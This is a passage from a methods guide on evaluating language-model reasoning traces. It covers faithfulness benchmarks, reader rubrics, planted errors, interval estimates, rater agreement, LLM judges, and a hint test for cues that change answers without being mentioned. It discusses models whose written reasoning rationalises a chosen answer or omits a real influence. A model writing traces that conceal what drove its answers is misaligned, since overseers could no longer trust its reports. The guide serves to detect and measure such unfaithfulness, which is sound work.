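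Levy and colleagues tested people, while Du and colleagues tested only language models, and most of the Du results come from one very small model's responses. The studies also covered different questions. One was whether a step triggers a particular later sentence, and the other was whether it raises the chance of the answer. "Okay, let's see" can change a later sentence without affecting the answer, and a step can make the answer more likely without triggering that sentence. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) instead measures whether the model's answer changes when the numbers in a step are slightly altered, with the earlier steps either intact or also altered. It calls steps with little effect "decorative". Two studies may therefore reach different conclusions about which steps mattered in the same trace without either being wrong.

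### Traces that experts labelled unfaithful

For *FAITHCOT-BENCH*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked readers to judge whole traces instead of single steps. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered questions in logic, general knowledge, algebra and biology. Two experts in language model reasoning then labelled over 1,000 traces as faithful or unfaithful.

The experts worked from the text alone. They looked for signs that the model had justified an answer it had already chosen, such as arguing only for that answer, and for breaks in the argument, such as a skipped step or an unexplained reversal. They labelled the traces separately, discussed cases where they disagreed or lacked confidence, and then checked each other's labels. They discarded any case they couldn't resolve. Their final agreement was very high, with a kappa between 0.81 and 0.97, but the discussions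 and discarded cases must have contributed to that.

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that visible signs are a practical substitute for the model's internal reasoning, which nobody can observe directly. A trace that skips a step may accurately reflect a model that skipped it. Readers relying on visible signs would also miss cases where the model remembered the answer and wrote valid steps around it. They can also disagree about whether a sign is present. One published trace gives the origin of "coma" as a Greek word for deep sleep and ends with the conclusion that it didn't originally stand for anything. The experts labelled the trace unfaithful for overturning its earlier reasoning without explanation, but the steps contain no obvious reversal.

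The researchers compared 11 detection methods with the experts' labels. For three of the methods and for random guessing, the table shows the range of F1 scores, out of 100, across the four subjects. F1 combines precision with recall, which is the share of the traces the experts labeled unfaithful that the method flags.

| Traces from | Random guessing | Early answering | Added mistakes | LLM judge of the whole trace |
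|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35–44 | 48–53 | 48–67 | 68–79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35–47 | 29–48 | 38–59 | 65–76 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10–38 | 11–36 | 15–46 | 51–71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14–35 | 30–63 | 38–44 | 42–55 |

The LLM judge usually matched the experts best. Shen and colleagues give 65 to 77 as the typical range for judges, but most scores on the traces from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini are lower. They suggest that stronger models write more plausible explanations, which makes unfaithfulness harder to detect. That may be true, but some of the drop comes from the scoring, since random guessing also tends to score lower on these models because fewer of their traces are labeled unfaithful.

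Early answering and added mistakes are versions of the truncation and error-insertion tests. They intervene on the model, yet they often match the labels poorly. Shen and colleagues explain that such tests work only when they alter a step that the answer depends on. Another explanation is that the labels record how the text reads. The judge reads the same text as the experts, and its instructions describe the same warning signs, so it is likely to agree with them more often than an experiment on the model does. High agreement therefore shows that a judge can apply the experts' criteria, but not that the judge or the experts have identified what produced the answer.

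The labels are more useful as a record of visible flaws. The experts marked 23% of the traces with right answers as unfaithful (185 of 790), compared with 52% of those with wrong answers (204 of 393). Many of the flaws they recorded, such as skipped steps and irrelevant justifications, are faults in the argument regardless of what the model did internally.

### Claims that the text can support

Readers can judge the argument on the page without knowing which sentences influenced the model, and experts with a reference solution do this fairly reliably for mathematics. In the sprint example, a reader can see that sentence B contains everything needed for the answer, that 3 × 3 × 60 = 540, and that C and D add nothing to the argument. These judgments are correct even though C changed the next sentence and B didn't. But the reader can't tell whether the model took the 60 from B or from the question,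 or whether it would have written the same text without C.

If a trace contains a wrong remainder and later lines use it, the written argument doesn't establish the answer. A reader can see this without knowing whether the model relied on that line. To find out whether the wrong remainder caused a wrong answer, they would need to correct it and let the model continue from there, preferably many times.

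Praise for a self-check needs similar care. In the geometry problem, a reader can say that the model found a sign error and that a valid solution required correcting it. Saying that the check saved the answer also implies that the model would otherwise have missed it, but in about half the continuations from just before that step, the model reached the same answer anyway.

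## How to run a reading test that supports a conclusion

A reading test should begin with a claim that readers could find to be false. "Model A reasons better than model B" is too vague. "On new probability problems at school level, model A's written steps are sound more often than model B's" specifies a task, a property and a comparison. Before running either model, the tester should write down the claim and the result that would count against it. Without a written claim, people tend to settle for judging whatever the outputs do well. Someone who meant to check validity may find the traces hard to follow and report instead that the traces were thorough.

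The text to collect depends on the claim. A claim about the steps in a trace needs the whole trace, so the tester needs an open-weight model or a hosted service that returns the trace, as DeepSeek's does. The usual mistake is to read summaries and then report on the model's reasoning. If a product shows only summaries, the tester can instead ask for a full worked solution in the reply and test a claim about that solution. This claim is narrower, but it may be all the team needs if its users will see only the reply.

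### Prompts and runs

The tester should choose all the prompts before seeing any output. About half the vibe-testers in the survey by Itzhak and colleagues improvised theirs. Someone who writes each prompt after reading the last answer will keep returning to whatever strength or weakness they just noticed, and the final tally won't apply to any particular kind of task.

New prompts are better than published ones, which may be in the model's training data. Nwadike and colleagues recommend that benchmarks come with a program for generating new problems, and a tester can do something similar by changing the numbers and setting of real tasks. But variants of one problem tend to be easy or hard together, so 60 problems made from six templates carry less information than 60 separate ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of a reading-comprehension benchmark with several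 questions on each passage, where the standard error was three times as large once the calculation allowed for this grouping.

Repeat runs matter because a model samples its text. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, points out that a model can differ from itself between runs by more than the reported gap between two models. If readers only have time for a fixed number of traces, though, every extra run means one question fewer. Miller works out the trade-off for questions whose difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial. With n questions and K runs of each, the variance of the average score is

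(1/12 + 1/(6K)) / n

Suppose the readers have time for 60 traces. Running 60 questions once each gives a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, while running 20 questions three times each gives 8.3 points. Adding questions therefore gives a more precise estimate of how often a model's traces are sound than repeating runs does. Repeat runs are necessary to support a claim about consistency, or to tell whether a change to the prompt changed the answer.

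If each question is run more than once, the tester should average the results for each question and treat the question as the unit of analysis. Counting the 60 traces from 20 questions as 60 independent results would give a standard error of 6.5 points, which is too small.

Miller also advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is, just to make results more stable. Lowering it may turn a true-or-false question that the model gets right 60% of the time into one it always gets right, and one it gets right 40% of the time into one it always gets wrong. Repeated runs then agree with each other, but the score depends more on which questions the tester chose. It is better to test the settings people will actually use.

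### What readers should not know

Someone other than the readers should remove the model names, because readers who know that a model ranks highly may give it the benefit of the doubt. That person should also shuffle the traces so that one model's traces don't all come at the end of a long session, when readers may be skimming. If readers compare two traces side by side, each pair should appear in both orders, or a random draw should decide which comes first.

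Models have recognisable styles, so readers may still be able to tell which model wrote a trace after the names are removed. A simple check is to ask readers at the end to guess the model for each trace. If they are right much more often than chance, the report should say that they probably knew which models they were judging.

Readers should also record their verdict on the steps before they learn whether the answer is correct. Park and colleagues found that people report fewer errors in an argument when most people would accept its conclusion, and knowing that an answer is right may have the same effect.

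This conflicts with giving readers reference solutions, as Zheng and colleagues did for their experts. Having readers judge the traces in two passes solves most of the problem. They first judge every trace without the key and submit their verdicts. They then receive the reference solutions and may revise their verdicts, and the report gives both sets. A trace that they passed but that ends in a wrong answer is especially useful, because it probably contains an error they missed.

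### A rubric and some planted errors

The rubric should be short enough to remember and should settle the awkward cases in advance. For the probability problems it might read:

- A trace is sound if every step that the final answer relies on follows from the question and the earlier steps, and no necessary step is missing.
- An error that the trace later finds and corrects doesn't make it unsound, but the reader notes it.
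- For an unsound trace, the reader copies out the first faulty step and writes down what is wrong with it.
- A reader who can't decide writes "can't tell", and the report counts these traces separately.

The second rule matters because long traces are full of false starts. Without it, one reader will fail a trace for a mistake that the model corrected two lines later, and another will pass it. Missing steps need a separate mention because people overlook them more easily than contradictions.

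Two people should read every trace independently, and they should not discuss any until both have finished. It also helps to mix in some traces with errors that the tester has planted. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an evaluation method with known positive controls, meaning cases in which the effect is certain to be present, and planted errors do the same job here. Suppose readers miss 30% of faulty traces and wrongly reject 5% of sound ones. If 59% of the traces are really sound, the readers will pass

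0.95 × 0.59 + 0.30 × 0.41 ≈ 0.68

or 68% of them. Without the planted errors, nobody would know that the result was nine points too high.

### What eight out of ten can show

Suppose readers judge ten traces and find eight sound. The textbook 95% interval, which relies on the central limit theorem, is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Here it runs from 55% to 105%, although a rate can't exceed 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show with simulations that such intervals are usually too narrow for small tests. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one.

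| Sound traces | Textbook interval | Wilson interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 55%–105% | 49%–94% | 44%–97% |
| 10 of 10 | 100%–100% | 72%–100% | 69%–100% |
| 40 of 50 | 69%–91% | 67%–89% | 66%–90% |

The exact interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, runs from 44% to 97%. If the true rate of sound traces were 44%, eight or more out of ten would be sound only 2.5% of the time. If it were 97%, eight or fewer would be sound 2.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson's interval because the exact one is somewhat wider than necessary, but both lead to the same practical conclusion, that eight out of ten is compatible with a model whose traces are unsound more often than not and also with one whose traces are almost always sound.

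*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents software for small evaluations that reports no statistics below 15 items. This cutoff is partly a judgment call, but it seems a sensible minimum. A test with fewer traces can still show that a serious fault occurs, since one clear example is enough, but not how often it occurs.

### Comparing two models

Two models should answer the same questions, because this removes much of the variation caused by some questions being harder than others. Suppose readers compare 20 pairs of traces and prefer model A's in 14. If the readers had no real preference, each comparison would be like a coin toss, and the chance of A winning 14 or more would be 5.8%. Doubling this to include equally lopsided results for model B gives a p-value of about 0.12. With 15 wins, it would be about 0.04.

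A single comparison can therefore decide whether a result passes the usual 5% threshold. That is a good reason to fix the number of comparisons in advance, since a tester who keeps adding pairs until the total passes will find a "significant" difference between identical models far more than 5% of the time. Falling short of 15 wins isn't evidence that the models are equal, because even if readers really preferred model A 70% of the time, a test with 20 pairs would reach 15 wins only about 42% of the time.

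Readers may prefer one trace to another for its style, so to support a claim about soundness they should judge each trace against the rubric. The same calculation then applies to the questions where the verdicts on the two traces differ. Suppose that, out of 40 questions, only model A's trace is sound on 14, only model B's is sound on 6, and the verdicts match on the other 20. The p-value is again 0.12. For small samples, Arawjo recommends McNemar's mid-p test, a slightly less cautious version of the calculation, which gives 0.08.

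Comparing more than two models makes it more likely that at least one difference will appear significant by chance. Chandrahas reanalysed a published MMLU ranking of nine models, which form 36 pairs. After correction for 36 comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant.

### How much two readers agree

Suppose that two readers judge 60 traces from one model, with these results:

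| | Reader 2: sound | Reader 2: unsound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1: sound | 36 | 8 | 44 |
| Reader 1: unsound | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Total | 40 | 20 | 60 |

They agree on 48 of the 60, or 80%. Some of that agreement would occur even if they weren't reading the traces, because both say "sound" most of the time. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance from each reader's totals. Reader 1 says "sound" for 44 of 60 traces and reader 2 for 40 of 60, so

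pₑ = (44/60 × 40/60) + (16/60 × 20/60) ≈ 0.578

κ = (0.800 − 0.578) / (1 − 0.578) ≈ 0.53

The readers' agreement is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The same 80% can give a very different kappa. Suppose both readers had called 46 traces sound and 2 unsound, and had disagreed on the other 12, with each reader calling 6 of those sound. Kappa would be only 0.13, because they would have agreed on just 2 of the 14 traces that at least one of them called unsound, and unsound traces are what the test is meant to find.

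Kappa is also uncertain with 60 traces. A study of hearing tests, *Modified T2 Statistics for Improved Detection of Aided Cortical Auditory Evoked Potentials*, uses this formula for its standard error:

SE = √( pₒ(1 − pₒ) / (n(1 − pₑ)²) )

For the example, this gives a standard error of 0.12 and a 95% interval from about 0.29 to 0.77. Verbal labels for kappa add little because common scales disagree. *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System*, a study of how clinicians classify blood-flow recordings, lists two scales, and a kappa of 0.53 is "moderate" on one and "weak" on the other.

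A kappa of 0.53 supports the claim that the rubric's verdicts are partly reproducible. It doesn't show that the verdicts are right, since both readers may miss the same errors. It is also too low to let one reader judge model A and another judge model B, because a difference between the readers could look like a difference between the models. The most useful result may be a range for the share of sound traces. Both readers passed 36 traces (60%) and at least one passed 48 (80%), so the reported share will fall between these percentages, depending on how the readers settle the 12 disputes.

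### Using a language model to read more traces

A team with hundreds of traces may want an LLM judge to read most of them. Teams commonly check that the judge agrees well with people on a small sample, then analyse its scores as if people had given them. Arawjo found in simulations that this produces false positives even when agreement is high. For ratings on a scale such as 1 to 5, the risk was greatest when measured agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers often call almost perfect. For yes-or-no verdicts, higher kappa reduced the risk but did not remove it. A judge can agree with people about most traces and still have a slight bias, such as favouring longer ones, and with enough traces that bias will produce a statistically significant result.

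Arawjo instead recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses human verdicts to correct the judge's. In its simplest form, people read a random sample of the traces, and the tester adds the average difference between their verdicts and the judge's to the judge's overall result. Suppose the judge passes 82% of 300 traces. In a random sample of 60, it passes 80% and the human readers pass 68%, which is 12 points lower. The corrected estimate is 82 − 12 = 70%.

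The extra 240 traces help modestly. By Arawjo's formula, if the squared correlation between judge and readers is 0.4, they make the 60 human verdicts as informative as about 88 human verdicts alone. Arawjo considers the judge too poor to use if the squared correlation is below 0.2.

### Checking for an influence the model doesn't mention

None of this detects an influence that the trace leaves out. A tester can look for one with a small version of the hint test. For each of 20 multiple-choice questions, the tester picks one wrong option at random, then asks the question five times as it stands and five times with an added sentence such as "I think the answer is C", where C is the chosen option. Starting each run in a new conversation with any memory feature off keeps earlier answers from affecting later ones.

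Suppose the model picks the chosen option in 6 of 100 runs without the cue and in 31 of 100 with it. The cue then accounts for about 25 of the 31. If 12 of the 31 traces mention the user's opinion, 19 don't. Even if those 19 include all six answers expected without the cue, the cue changed about 13 answers without being mentioned in the trace.

The five runs of a question aren't independent, so the tester should again count questions, not runs. If the chosen option became more common on 11 questions, less common on one and equally common on eight, the coin-toss calculation for 11 out of 12 gives a p-value of about 0.006. Running the version without the cue a second time is also useful. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses this kind of null test, comparing two samples from the same model to show how large a difference can arise by chance. If the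 second batch gives 9 in 100 instead of 6, a rise to 31 with the cue is still clear, but a rise to 10 would not have been evidence that the cue had an effect.

A negative result applies only to the cue tested, and it doesn't rule out an effect even for that cue. If the cue changes the answer on none of the 20 questions, the true share of questions on which it changes the answer could still be as high as roughly 3 divided by 20, or 15%.

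Changes in the answers are visible in any product, including one that shows only summaries. But if the summary doesn't mention the cue, the tester can't tell whether the trace did. They can report that the user saw no acknowledgment, which may be what matters most to the user anyway. Other checks have similar limits:

| Check | What it requires | Possible with answers and summaries only? |
|---|---|---|
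| Are the answers correct? | Answers and a key | Yes |
| Is the solution in the reply sound? | A full solution in the reply | Yes |
| Is the trace sound? | The raw trace | No |
| Does a cue change the answer? | Repeated answers | Yes |
| Does the trace mention the cue? | The raw trace | No |
| Does the answer change if someone cuts or alters the trace? | Control over the text the model continues from | No |
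| Do the activations already contain the answer? | The model's activations | No |

A tester can do the third and fifth checks with a hosted service that returns the raw trace, but generally needs to run an open-weight model for the last two.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Nwadike and colleagues propose three levels of evidence for claims about reasoning. At Level 0, researchers report only whether the final answers are correct. At Level 1, they also present the traces, but without testing them. At Level 2, they check whether the steps are valid. For claims that the answer depends on the steps, Nwadike and colleagues recommend also altering a step and recording how often the answer changes as expected.

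| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "It solves these problems" | Level 0: answers compared with a key, plus the settings |
| "It writes out its working" | Level 1: the traces |
| "Its working is sound" | Level 2: a verdict on the steps of each trace |
| "Its answers depend on its working" | An intervention on the steps |

An ordinary reading of a few traces reaches only Level 1, however impressive the traces seem. Level 2 has two measures. The step validity rate is the average share of valid steps in a trace, and the verified solution rate is the share of traces in which every step is valid. The two can make the same traces look very different. If two out of ten ten-step traces contain one invalid step each, the step validity rate is 98% and the verified solution rate is 80%. The verified solution rate is usually more relevant for someone relying on the argument, and it depends less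 on how the checker divides the text into steps. Under the strict definition, a trace with an invalid step fails even if the model later corrects the error, so a tester whose rubric forgives corrected errors should say so.

Nwadike and colleagues prefer mechanical checks, such as a program that verifies the arithmetic. Where no such check exists, they accept judgment by rubric as weaker evidence. It makes sense to have a program check the arithmetic first and then have readers judge the inferences.

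If altering steps in the intervention test often changes the model's answers, that is fairly good evidence that the answers depend on the text. A low rate of change is ambiguous, because the model may have corrected the altered steps rather than ignored them.

### A sample report

The report below describes an imaginary test with invented figures, including the 60 traces from the agreement example. It fits on a page and gives enough detail for someone else to repeat the test or dispute the result.

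| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim, written on 14 September 2026 | On new school-level probability problems, more than half of Model M's traces are sound. |
| Task | 60 word problems, each with one numerical answer. A teacher who took no further part wrote them, without templates, before any run. |
| Model | Model M, version 2.1, open weights, downloaded on 12 August 2026. |
| Settings | Default temperature, limit of 8,000 tokens, no tools, no system prompt, one run per problem. |
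| Text | The full trace of every response. We excluded none. |
| Readers | Two mathematics teachers, working separately, with the four-line rubric and no answer key. They read the traces in random order, mixed with 12 others in which we had planted one error each. They did not know which model wrote them. |
| Planted errors | Reader 1 found 9 of 12 and reader 2 found 10. |
| Agreement | 48 of 60 (80%), kappa 0.53, 95% interval 0.29 to 0.77. |
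| Sound traces | 41 of 60 (68%, Wilson interval 56% to 79%) after the readers discussed their 12 disagreements, still without the key. Both had passed 36 at first (60%, interval 47% to 71%). |
| Correct answers | 51 of 60 (85%, interval 74% to 92%). Twelve of the 51 came with an unsound trace. Two traces that the readers passed ended in a wrong answer, so they missed at least two errors. |
| Conclusion | The settled verdicts support the claim. The stricter count of traces that both readers passed independently doesn't, because its interval includes 50%. |
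| Level of evidence | Level 2, by rubric. Errors that the model corrected did not count against a trace. |
| What the test does not show | Whether the answers depended on the written steps, or whether anything influenced them that the traces leave out. How the model does on other topics, on harder problems, at other settings or in later versions. How it compares with any other model. |
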